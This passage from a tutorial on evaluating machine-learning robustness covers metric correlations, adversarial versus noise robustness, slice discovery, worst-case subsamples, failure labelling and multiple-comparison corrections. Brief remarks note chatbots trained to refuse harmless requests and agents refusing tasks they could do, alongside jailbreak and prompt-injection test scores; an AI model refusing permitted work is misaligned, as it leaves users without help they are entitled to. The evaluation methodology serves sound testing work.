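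The team then fitted a line to predict each metric from ImageNet accuracy and kept the residuals, the differences between each model's actual and predicted scores. They ran a principal component analysis on these residuals. This method finds the combination of metrics that varies most between models, then the combination that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each metric's values among the models. Only the first component explained significantly more variation than in the shuffled data, so the metrics had roughly one shared pattern beyond ImageNet accuracy.

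That pattern may partly reflect the scale of training. In the same paper, larger models and training sets greatly improved robustness scores but only slightly improved ImageNet accuracy. The analysis included just 39 models, so it could also have missed weaker patterns, and it did not cover attacks.

The team also retrained the models on 19 new tasks with 1,000 examples each. A model's average robustness score had a correlation of 0.73 with its average score on the new tasks. When the researchers controlled for clean accuracy by subtracting ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12.

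### Predicting performance under natural shift

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, included attacks in a much larger study. They further trained nine network designs, already trained on ImageNet, on other image collections, producing more than 31,000 networks. They tested these on 172 pairs of datasets, each pairing a test set resembling the training data with a shifted one containing the same classes.

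The researchers calculated correlations separately for each pair and then averaged them. Pairs differ in difficulty, so every model would score high on both tests in an easy pair and low on both in a hard one. Pooling all the results would therefore have created a misleading correlation even if the scores were unrelated within each pair.

Clean error predicted error on shifted data better than any other measure available from a single dataset. Error under attack and error on corrupted images predicted it too. To test whether they improved on clean error alone, the team predicted each network's accuracy on shifted data from its clean accuracy and correlated the residuals with the other measures. Error under attack added little or nothing, and error on corrupted images added only slightly more.

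This adjustment can make a measure look less informative than it is, because it removes the influence of clean accuracy from the shifted scores but not from the attack scores. For ordinary correlations, the result equals the partial correlation multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between attack scores and clean accuracy. If r were 0.9, a perfect partial correlation would appear as 0.44. The study used rank correlations, for which the formula is only approximate, but its small adjusted values could still understate a modest link.

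Error on other shifted datasets for the same task was a better predictor than clean error, and it remained informative after the adjustment. A developer preparing a model for a new hospital would therefore probably learn more from testing it on another unfamiliar hospital's data than from testing it on familiar images with added noise.

Wenzel and colleagues also looked for a few underlying factors that could explain all the scores. One factor was common to errors on clean, attacked and corrupted images, while another appeared only in the scores on naturally shifted data. So for these networks, the scores on attacked and corrupted images measured much the same thing, and the scores on naturally shifted data measured something partly separate.

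The type of shift matters too. Corruption scores predicted performance better for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real photographs than for the reverse. On a few pairs of datasets, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differed widely on the shifted data. The researchers never saw accuracy on the shifted data fall systematically as clean accuracy rose, though other work has since produced such cases with mislabelled data.

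### Why one study found almost no correlations

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers tested more than 500 models on three tasks from the WILDS collection: identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs, land use in satellite images, and cancer in tissue slides. They measured clean accuracy, robustness to shift, robustness to attack, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs unlike the training data. For most pairs of these properties, R² was below 0.2, equivalent to a correlation weaker than about 0.45.

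Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the scores are calculated. The shift score is a model's accuracy on shifted data, averaged over three shifts, divided by its clean accuracy. The attack score is its accuracy under attack divided by its clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy removes much of the advantage that a better model has on every test.

They also sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average before calculating the correlations. Suppose one method raises both shift and attack scores by 10 points for every model trained with it. Subtracting the group average removes this gain from both scores, so the method no longer contributes to the correlation between them. The low R² values mean that among models trained with similar methods, a good score on one property is a weak predictor of scores on the others.

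A training method can still improve several properties at once. Combining the outputs of several models improved every property except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial training was the only method that consistently made models much more robust to attacks. It reduced clean accuracy and robustness to shift for the wildlife photographs, but had no consistent effect on robustness to shift in the other two tasks.

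There were a few exceptions to the low correlations. Models that kept more of their accuracy under shift tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks, mainly because of models pretrained on other data. Clean accuracy and robustness to attack had a weak negative correlation.

Corso and colleagues also found that accuracy under one shift predicted accuracy under another less well than clean accuracy did. In Wenzel and colleagues' study of 31,000 networks, however, accuracy on other shifted data was the best predictor. The results may differ partly because Corso's team compared single shifts, one of which was synthetic corruption. Wenzel's team averaged over all the other shifted datasets available for a task, which makes the predictor less dependent on any one dataset.

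### Noise and attacks

Robustness to random noise and robustness to small attacks are linked by geometry, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain. Suppose a tester makes many copies of an image and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

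d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation.

A model that is right on 99% of noisy copies of an image can still be easy to attack, because the nearest error can be much closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. With colour values from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate on noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, which is more than 20 times as far.

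Neural networks don't have perfectly flat decision boundaries, but the distances to the nearest errors found with PGD were mostly close to the formula's predictions. Adversarially trained models deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

The formula also suggests why a random test can miss a weakness that an attacker finds easily. When σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.5 away if the model fails on about one noisy copy in 3.5 million, and 0.37 away if it fails on one in 10,000. A test with 100 noisy copies per image would usually find no errors in either case. This is consistent with the earlier results for probabilistically robust training, which protected a CIFAR-10 model against random changes but not against attacks.

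Training for one kind of robustness can improve another. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under random noise and blur, and training with random noise moderately improved robustness to attacks. Several published defences, including the random resizing described earlier, had only hindered the attacker's search, and they did not improve accuracy under noise. A simple noise test could have raised doubts about these defences before anyone designed a better attack.

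The link doesn't extend to every corruption. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained model scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. It also did worse in fog. This is probably because these corruptions alter many pixels in a coordinated way and move the image far from the original, so having no errors close to the original gives little protection. The adversarially trained model still had the better average over all corruptions, so the average alone doesn't reveal the 30-point loss on contrast.

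Ford and colleagues found an exception even for noise. An adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but handled random noise no better than a normally trained model, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

Details of the test can also affect these comparisons. One ImageNet model scored 57% when the researchers added severe noise directly to the images, but 10% on the published versions, which had been saved as compressed JPEG files. If one study uses the published files and another adds the noise itself, their corruption scores may rank models differently for that reason alone.

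### When training against attacks weakens robustness to shift

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, such as the background of a photograph. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. An attacker can shift the output by at most ε · ‖θ‖, where ε is the limit on how much the attacker can change the input, θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ is its size. How that size is measured depends on how the attacker's limit is measured.

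If the attacker has an ℓ2 limit, the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a model puts a weight of 1 on a bird's shape, an attacker can shift the output by ε. If the background nearly always agrees with the shape in training, weights of 0.5 on both shape and background give almost the same predictions, but the attacker can shift the output by only about 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favours using the background, which is harmful when an image shows a duck in a field.

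With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, and the size of θ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker can shift the output by ε whether the model uses only the shape or splits the weight, so splitting it gives no advantage unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the background feature's values were twice as large, a weight of 0.25 on it would have the same effect on predictions, and the maximum shift would fall to 0.75ε.

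To test the theory on real networks, the researchers compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, ten for each type of limit, with ordinary models of the same two designs. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much lower accuracy was with random backgrounds than with backgrounds typical of the object's class. The other test used pictures of land birds and water birds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, and they measured how much accuracy fell when it didn't match.

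| Test | ℓ2 models that lost more than the ordinary model | ℓ∞ models that lost more |
|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Birds on the wrong background | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the first test, one ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary version lost 9.7%. The evidence that models lose more accuracy than the ordinary version is strong for ℓ2 training but weak for ℓ∞ training, where about half of the models would lose more by chance.

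Moayeri and colleagues also divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, where corruption leaves the usual backgrounds in place, the ratio was about the same for all models. On ObjectNet, where objects appear in unusual settings, it was lower for adversarially trained models. This result is harder to interpret than the background tests, partly because ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint of objects. In addition, less accurate models often keep a smaller share of their accuracy under natural shift, as in the earlier example of two classifiers with zero effective robustness. Adversarially trained models have lower clean accuracy, so their lower ratio doesn't prove that they rely more on spurious features.

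A spurious feature can improve robustness to attack. When researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour partly revealed the class, models trained on images with a stronger link between colour and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same link.

These results are compatible with those of Wenzel's team, who found no general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Wenzel's team varied the network design, the amount of data and ordinary training choices, but did not use adversarial training, so their attack scores could rise and fall with the general quality of the networks. Moayeri's team trained models specifically to resist attacks, which changed the features the models relied on.

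### How the choice of models changes a correlation

Five CIFAR-10 models from earlier sections show how much a correlation can depend on which models a study includes:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' model (2017) | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| Top RobustBench entry, late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' model (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Published defence that failed | 93.8% | 0.3% |
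| Ordinary model | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Among the first three models, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.99. Adding the last two changes it to −0.39. Five hand-picked models can't establish a general pattern, but differences in protection against attacks explain this reversal. Among effectively protected models, those with better designs and more training data do better on both measures. Protection tends to reduce clean accuracy, so unprotected models tend to have higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than protected ones.

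The correlation between two tests also depends on how widely the models vary. Suppose clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data have a correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of models. If a developer's shortlist has only a quarter as much spread in clean accuracy, and the regression line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.46. Published correlations from diverse collections of models will therefore usually overstate how well one test can substitute for another when the candidates have similar accuracy.

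### Evidence from language models

Few studies have measured several kinds of robustness on the same large group of current language models. The results for image classifiers may not carry over, because the geometric link between noise and attacks has no obvious equivalent for text. Jailbreak tests check what a model refuses, while tests with reworded questions usually check whether its answers are correct, so there is no strong reason to expect one score to predict the other.

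Ranking the five safety filters in the previous section by accuracy gives almost opposite orders on public and new prompts, with a rank correlation of −0.9. But five filters is a small sample, and harmless prompts were much rarer in the new set, so a filter that blocks too much loses less accuracy there. The reversal may therefore partly reflect how readily each filter blocks requests rather than how well it recognises new attacks.

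The same problem could affect successive versions of a chatbot. If a developer trains a new version to refuse more often, it may resist more jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests, including ordinary questions worded unusually. Comparing versions can help identify such trade-offs because versions of one chatbot often have more in common than rival products do, but only if the developer runs the same tests on each.

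A newer version isn't always more robust. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4-thinking on resisting prompt injection. That score covers only one kind of attack, so it doesn't show whether the newer model handles rewordings, shifted data or unseen cases better or worse. A company that upgrades would need to repeat the tests for every kind of robustness it relies on.

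## Exploratory analysis of robustness results

Exploratory analysis is a search through the individual results for explanations of why A does better on data from a new source or why B does better on reworded inputs. Counting how many tests each model wins doesn't explain these differences. Because the analysis relies on individual results, it can only use what the testers recorded.

### One row per attempt

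The most useful record is a table with one row for each combination of item, model, condition and attempt. The condition is the change the testers applied, such as a rewording or a blur of severity 3. Each row also needs the model's output, the judge's verdict and any features of the item that might help explain a failure. Here are four invented rows:

| Item | Model | Condition | Attempt | Output | Verdict | Topic | Words |
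|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | A | Original | 1 | 30 days | Right | Refunds | 18 |
| 212 | A | Rewording 7 | 1 | 60 days | Wrong | Refunds | 24 |
| 212 | B | Original | 1 | 30 days | Right | Refunds | 18 |
| 212 | B | Rewording 7 | 1 | 30 days | Right | Refunds | 24 |

The test of A and B on 20 rewordings of 1,000 items would produce 40,000 rows of results. An average doesn't preserve the individual results, so an analyst needs the rows to calculate other summaries later.

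Further columns should give the model and judge versions, the settings and the date. A crashed run needs its own verdict, because counting it as a wrong answer would lower the model's score for a fault in the test software. For an agent, the output is a transcript of the whole run, which can be very long. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for analysing such runs. The tool uses identifiers to link each result to its attempt, so reviewers can compare several attempts at one task.

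Testers should fill in the item features before they see the verdicts. Someone who knows that an item caused a failure may be quicker to label it "ambiguous".

### Plots of accuracy and failure

For noise, blur and attacks, the first plot to draw is accuracy against severity, with a line for each model. Averaging over severities hides how accuracy changes as severity increases. For example, one model might score 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% at five severities of blur, while another scores 92% at the first four and 32% at the fifth. Both average 80%. The second model is the better choice if the camera never produces the worst blur, but a poor one if it sometimes does.

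For distribution shift, an analyst can reuse the plot of shifted accuracy against clean accuracy. Colouring each model's point by its training data can show whether one baseline fits all the models or some groups need separate baselines.

A histogram of each item's failure rate across rewordings or repeated attempts shows whether failures are spread over many items or concentrated on a few. This determines how much repeated attempts add to the risk. Model A is wrong on 10% of all rewordings. If every item had this failure rate, A would get only 12% of items right on all 20 rewordings. It actually gets 68% of them right every time, so its failures are concentrated. Model B's failures are even more concentrated, as it gets 80% of items right every time, compared with the 10% that an even spread would give.

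Some of the spread in any histogram of failures per item is sampling noise. If every item had a true failure rate of 10% and was attempted 20 times, about 12% of items would show no failures and 13% would show four or more.

A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its stated confidence can't replace repeated tests. Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, a sample report from an automatic tool, includes a "prediction stability" score, which is the gap in confidence between a classifier's top two answers. In the sample, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83% accuracy has an average gap of 0.85 when it is right and 0.44 when it is wrong, but the gap is over 0.80 for 17% of its wrong answers.

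These figures help find confident mistakes, but they don't measure robustness to any change, because the tool doesn't alter the images to calculate them. Rescaling a classifier's raw scores would change the gaps but not its predictions. The report's list of confused classes is more useful. It shows that the classifier labels 16.8% of cats as dogs, which gives an analyst an obvious group of photographs to look at.

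### Where two models disagree

To compare two models directly, an analyst can sort the items into four groups: both right, only A right, only B right, and both wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the sizes of these groups. On the 1,000 items from the new source, A gets 820 right and B gets 800, which is compatible with either of these extremes:

| | Fewest disagreements | Most disagreements |
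|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 620 |
| Only A right | 20 | 200 |
| Only B right | 0 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 180 | 0 |

In the first case, A gets every item right that B does, plus 20 more, so there would be little reason to study B's answers. In the second, each model gets a large set of items right that the other gets wrong, and at least one model is right on every item. The developer could then look for a feature that separates the two sets and perhaps send each kind of item to the model that handles it better.

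When comparing two models, the items that only one gets right are more informative than those that both get wrong, which may just be hard or mislabelled. *BehaviorBox* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It searches for kinds of text on which two models perform differently, partly because errors are much less clearly defined for generated text than for classification.

### Sites X and Y

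A slice is a subset of items that share a describable feature. Suppose the developer's table has a column for the site that each shifted item came from. Sorting the 1,000 invented items by site gives:

| | Items | A right | B right | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 900 | 774 | 726 | 86% | 80.7% |
| Site Y | 100 | 46 | 74 | 46% | 74% |
| Both | 1,000 | 820 | 800 | 82% | 80% |

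A leads by 2 points overall, but B leads by 28 points at site Y. Site X supplies nine tenths of the items, so A's lead of 5.3 points there outweighs B's lead at site Y in the average. The table also rules out the case with only 20 disagreements, because A alone must be right on at least 48 items at site X and B alone on at least 28 at site Y.

A's overall lead on this test depends on the mix of sites. If site Y supplied 16% of the items, both models would score 79.6%, and B would lead if the share were any larger. A developer who expects to sell mainly to sites like Y should therefore prefer B.

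With 100 items, the 28-point gap has a margin of error of about ±13 points if the models' errors are independent. Paired intervals, which account for how often the models agree on the same items, are more exact. The gap is too large to dismiss as sampling noise, but this calculation doesn't account for how many other slices the developer looked at before finding this one.

The split doesn't explain why A fails at site Y. The site might use different equipment, have harder cases or follow another labelling rule. Comparing A's accuracy on items of the same type at the two sites would help separate these causes.

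### Finding slices automatically

Sorting by site works only if somebody recorded the site. For photographs and free text, the feature that matters is often missing from the table. Slice discovery methods try to find weak groups without it. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, divided the task into three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar content get similar numbers.
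2. **Slice.** A clustering method groups items that have similar embeddings, similar correct labels and similar predictions. A setting controls how much weight the labels and predictions get. More weight makes each group more uniform in its type of error, while less weight makes its content more alike.
3. **Describe.** The method averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks, from a list of thousands of phrases, the one whose embedding fits the result best.

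The subtraction in the last step removes what the whole class has in common. Without it, the best description for a group of bird photographs might be "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation the model relied on, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found the known slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Failing to find a weak slice is therefore poor evidence that a model has none, and the researchers warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that even this kind of test can be too easy, because these methods do better on models with a single planted weakness than on models with several, which are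 more realistic.

A person still has to interpret the groups, and can easily get them wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer science students groups of photographs that a model often failed on. The students described the kind of photograph they thought caused the failures, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected other photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

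| How the researchers chose the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random sample of errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random sample was statistically significant. Descriptions of coherent groups were no more likely to be correct. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out an unrepresentative set of failures. For example, if a model misses 20 of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, which is no worse than its usual rate, a method that returns only those 20 would wrongly suggest that the model does especially badly on broccoli on pizza.

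People also interpret the same group differently. Three students described each group from the two methods. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all different for 30%.

More recent methods are designed to use human judgement or statistical checks earlier. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses labels for a limited number of items to guide the search, and tests this on toxicity classification. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with a proposed explanation for a vision model's failures, then finds matching examples and checks for a trend in the errors. Checking an explanation on matching items, including those the model got right, avoids the mistake in the broccoli example.

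### The worst subsample

A developer can use slices to find where the model fails, but may also want to know how far accuracy could fall if the mix of cases changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate this from an existing test set by looking for the subsample of a given size on which the model does worst.

In a simple version with sites X and Y, suppose only the mix of sites may change and the subsample must contain a stated fraction of the 1,000 items. The worst choice for both models is to take the items from site Y first, then fill the remaining places with typical items from site X.

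| Fraction kept | Share from site Y | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 62.5% | 16% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 78% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 46% | 74% |

The lines for A and B cross at a fraction of 62.5%, where site Y supplies 16% of the items. B is more robust to larger changes in the mix.

Real data have many features, and some of them should stay as they are. The method therefore divides the variables into a set Z whose distribution stays fixed, a set W whose distribution may shift for a given Z, and the rest. For a fraction k, the worst-case loss is

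R(k) = max over h of E[ h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z) ] / k, with E[ h(W, Z) | Z ] = k.

Here μ is the model's expected loss for given values of W and Z, and h is 1 for the selected cases and 0 for the others. The condition on the right keeps the same fraction of cases for every value of Z, so the distribution of Z doesn't change.

The selection uses expected loss rather than actual errors. Otherwise an analyst could pick out the cases that the model got wrong, and any model with a 10% error rate would score zero on its worst tenth. The procedure is:

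1. Choose Z, W and k, and divide the test data into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and use the others to train a second model that predicts the first model's loss from W and Z.
3. For each value of Z, estimate the cut-off above which the highest fraction k of predicted losses lies.
4. Select the cases above the cut-off in the part set aside, and use their actual losses to correct the predicted ones.
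5. Repeat for every part, average the results, and then try smaller values of k.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this to two models that detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors at different hospitals order laboratory tests at different rates, and a model may rely on whether a doctor ordered a test. The researchers therefore held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let the pattern of test orders shift. Both models were random forests trained on the same data. The "classical" model was trained in the ordinary way, while the "robust" one was trained with a method meant to keep it stable when test ordering changes.

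On 10,000 patients kept out of training, the robust model's advantage grew as the fraction shrank, but it was statistically significant only for fractions of 10% or less. The evidence for choosing the robust model is therefore strongest if the developer expects a drastic change in test ordering. Each model's curve uses that model's own worst cases, so at a given fraction the two accuracies may be for different patients.

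The team checked the method on data from a second hospital. Doctors there ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first hospital, though the patients were similar. The worst subsample from the first hospital had the same 23% ordering rate when it made up 39% of the data. The classical model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was about equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one other hospital, from the same network.

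Among the worst subsamples, smaller ones had a weaker link between having sepsis and getting the test, which may explain the failures. The model is therefore likely to do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

Accuracy is a poor target here, as it was for the X-ray classifier that always gave the same answer. Only 2.1% of patients in the full dataset had sepsis, so a model that never reported it would look both accurate and stable. The method also can't create cases that are missing from the data, so records from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Small fractions need a lot of data because the estimate becomes much noisier as k falls.

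The subsample on which a model performs worst is a mixture of cases that an analyst still has to describe. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that learns simple rules for telling the worst cases from the rest. The paper tests a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who doesn't, was 0.986 overall and 0.919 for the worst 5% of cases.

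The rules led to 13 weak subgroups. The worst, patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, had an AUROC of 0.81. An exhaustive search of all 34,716 slices defined by one or two features returned 748 weak ones, including those 13. In simulations with a planted weak subgroup, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and the newer method 83% of the time, though the difference was not statistically significant. The exhaustive search is safer when missing a weak subgroup would be dangerous, but someone then has to review hundreds of overlapping slices.

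### Reading and grouping failures

None of these methods shows whether a recorded failure is genuine, so analysts also need to read some of the failures. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one failure of a type that makes up 10% of the total. For A and B, it makes sense to sample separately from the items that only A got wrong and those that only B got wrong, and to hide which model wrote each answer.

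An agent's transcript can show that a tool was missing or that the agent refused a task it could do. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends reading a few transcripts by hand before turning a question into a "scanner", a function that looks for a specific signal in every transcript. People then check a subset of the scanner's results. The institute suggests that several people may be needed for matters of judgement, such as whether an output is harmful.

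In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), people read the records of programming agents and built a list of failure types as they went. The readers could give a run more than one type, and for agents that used tools they also marked the step where the decisive mistake appeared. The study used Cohen's kappa to measure how well readers agreed:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

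Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of failures and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Reading thousands of transcripts takes too long, so newer tools give most of the work to language models. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model analyses and labels every wrong answer, then merges the labels into broader categories. Transluce's *Docent Agent* can compare two versions of a model, find where one got worse and read the failing transcripts. It cites the runs behind each claim so that a person can check it.

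Some tools also test the descriptions they produce. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures by their embeddings and has people check both the verdicts and the description of each group. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. A vague description such as "the agent made a reasoning error" would fail that test.

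Grouping can also expose faults in the test. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on biological data analysis, found groups with clear causes, such as agents that submitted every gene above a threshold when the task asked for a short list. Its researchers set aside three other groups because those groups showed no agent failures. If such cases stay in the results and affect one model more than another, they distort the comparison.

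Evidence on the reliability of these groupings is mixed. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that a person and a language model agreed fairly well on the names of failures, with a kappa of 0.72 for failures described in research papers and 0.81 for failures from the code-sharing site GitHub. *TRUE* (2026) tested whether the same failure types reappear in smaller samples. Jaccard similarity, the number of types that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either, was at least 0.59. Two lists of five types score 0.67 if they share four and 0.43 if they share three. Finding the same types again shows that a method is stable, but a stable method can still group failures incorrectly.

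The most worrying results come from *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026). Human and model raters agreed closely on whether answers were correct (kappas of 0.85 to 0.93), but much less on the type of failure (0.05 to 0.35). Half of the failures fitted more than one category, but the classifier gave each failure a single label by applying a series of tests in order. Swapping two of those tests changed the most common failure type for 11 of the 12 models. A claim about how a model usually fails could therefore depend entirely on the order of the tests.

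Part of the disagreement came from different instructions. When the researchers gave the model rater the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second round of human labels rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The two rounds of human labels agreed with each other at 0.66, so the model did almost as well as could be expected. An analyst who groups the failures of A and B should therefore allow several labels per failure, use the same written instructions for people and models, and check agreement on categories as well as on correctness.

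### False alarms from searching many slices

Every extra column in the results table gives an analyst another chance to find a difference that arose by chance. Suppose the developer compared models A and B on 40 slices and called a gap significant when its p-value was below 0.05. If the models were equally accurate on every slice, an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 comparisons would give false alarms, even if the slices overlapped. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

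The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance limit by the number of comparisons, so with 40 comparisons each p-value must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

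The Benjamini–Hochberg method aims instead to limit the average share of false alarms among the reported findings. With L comparisons and a limit of q, the analyst sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q · r / L.

The first r differences then count as findings. For 40 comparisons and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the second smallest and 0.025 for the tenth. This method suits a developer who wants a list of differences to retest and can accept a few false positives.

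The gap at site Y remains statistically significant after even the strictest of these corrections. A standard test that treats the models' errors as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0001. But the correction works only if the developer counts every slice they examined, including those they glanced at on a chart and forgot.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix the size of the gap, and the largest of 40 differences is likely to be exaggerated by chance. For example, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, looked for patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on LongBench v2, a test with long documents, and split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, the error rate was 36 points lower for questions with one feature than for the rest. The p-value was 0.008, which looks convincing alone but rises to 0.28 after correction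 for 34 candidates. In the holdout set, the difference was only 5 points.

The same team's main procedure fixes the list of features in advance and compares each difference with those produced by randomly shuffling the feature labels. A pattern is confirmed if it passes that comparison and the holdout set then shows a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction. The procedure confirmed six patterns on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. In the clearest, the error rate was 65% for questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% for the others. On LongBench v2, the procedure confirmed none of 41 candidates, though a standard slice search on the same results found a group with a 93% error rate.

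Shuffling was no better than the standard corrections here. Benjamini–Hochberg with a limit of 10% selected the same six patterns, and it selected none on the public tests. In simulations based on the LongBench v2 data with no real patterns, the team's procedure confirmed at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Strict checks also miss real differences when the samples are small. With 160 questions split in half, the team's procedure confirmed a true 10-point difference in only 3% of simulations, and the difference had to be about 36 points for that rate to reach roughly 80%. Finding no confirmed slices in a test of this size is therefore almost no evidence against gaps of 5 to 15 points, which could easily matter to users.

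Splitting the 1,000 shifted items would cause the same problem for A and B, because each half would have only about 50 items from site Y. Collecting new items from site Y would be better. About 200 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points, again assuming independent errors.

Before collecting new items for the retest, the developer should write down the hypothesis, for example "B is more accurate than A on items from site Y". They should also fix the versions of both models, the judge, the number of items, the smallest gap that would matter, and the rule for excluding faulty items. Otherwise the developer could respond to a disappointing retest by dropping a few awkward items or switching to a subset of site Y, which would turn the retest into another exploratory search. If the gap on the new items is 15 points, the developer should report 15 instead of the original 28,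 because they found the 28-point gap by searching.

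## Choosing and computing KPIs for robustness

The developer found B's lead at site Y by searching through results, so the claim needs a new test. To turn it into a KPI, the developer has to fix every choice that could change the number. A claim of robustness already names a target, a modifier, a domain of changes and a tolerance. The KPI also needs rules for sampling items, judging answers and combining the verdicts. Here is an invented specification for site Y:

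| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Notion | Robustness to distribution shift, measured as accuracy at a new site |
| Population | All items that site Y receives in November, from which testers draw 200 at random |
| Allowed changes | Only the change of site; testers don't alter the items |
| Attempts | One per item, with the settings customers get |
| Judge | Two people who can't see which model answered, and a third who settles disagreements |
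| Aggregation | Share of correct answers, with every item counting equally |
| Threshold | The lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 65% |
| Date | Fixed on 1 October, tested on 1 December, repeated every six months |

The threshold should depend on what the site needs, regardless of how A and B scored. For example, if staff at site Y check every answer, checking might take longer than doing the work by hand when accuracy is below 65%.

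The test is demanding because the threshold applies to the lower end of the interval. Under the specification above, a model must get at least 144 of the 200 items (72%) right to pass. If the threshold applied to measured accuracy instead, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 65% would pass about half the time. If B's true accuracy is the 74% from the exploratory results, it has about a 77% chance of passing. If the search overestimated B's accuracy and the true figure is 70%, B would still be good enough for the site but would have only a 29% chance of passing. Testing on 1,000 items would raise that chance to 92%.

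### Is A really better on unseen categories?

A got 140 of the 200 items from withheld categories right and B got 122, so A leads by 9 points. These are the results item by item:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 100 | 40 |
| A wrong | 22 | 38 |

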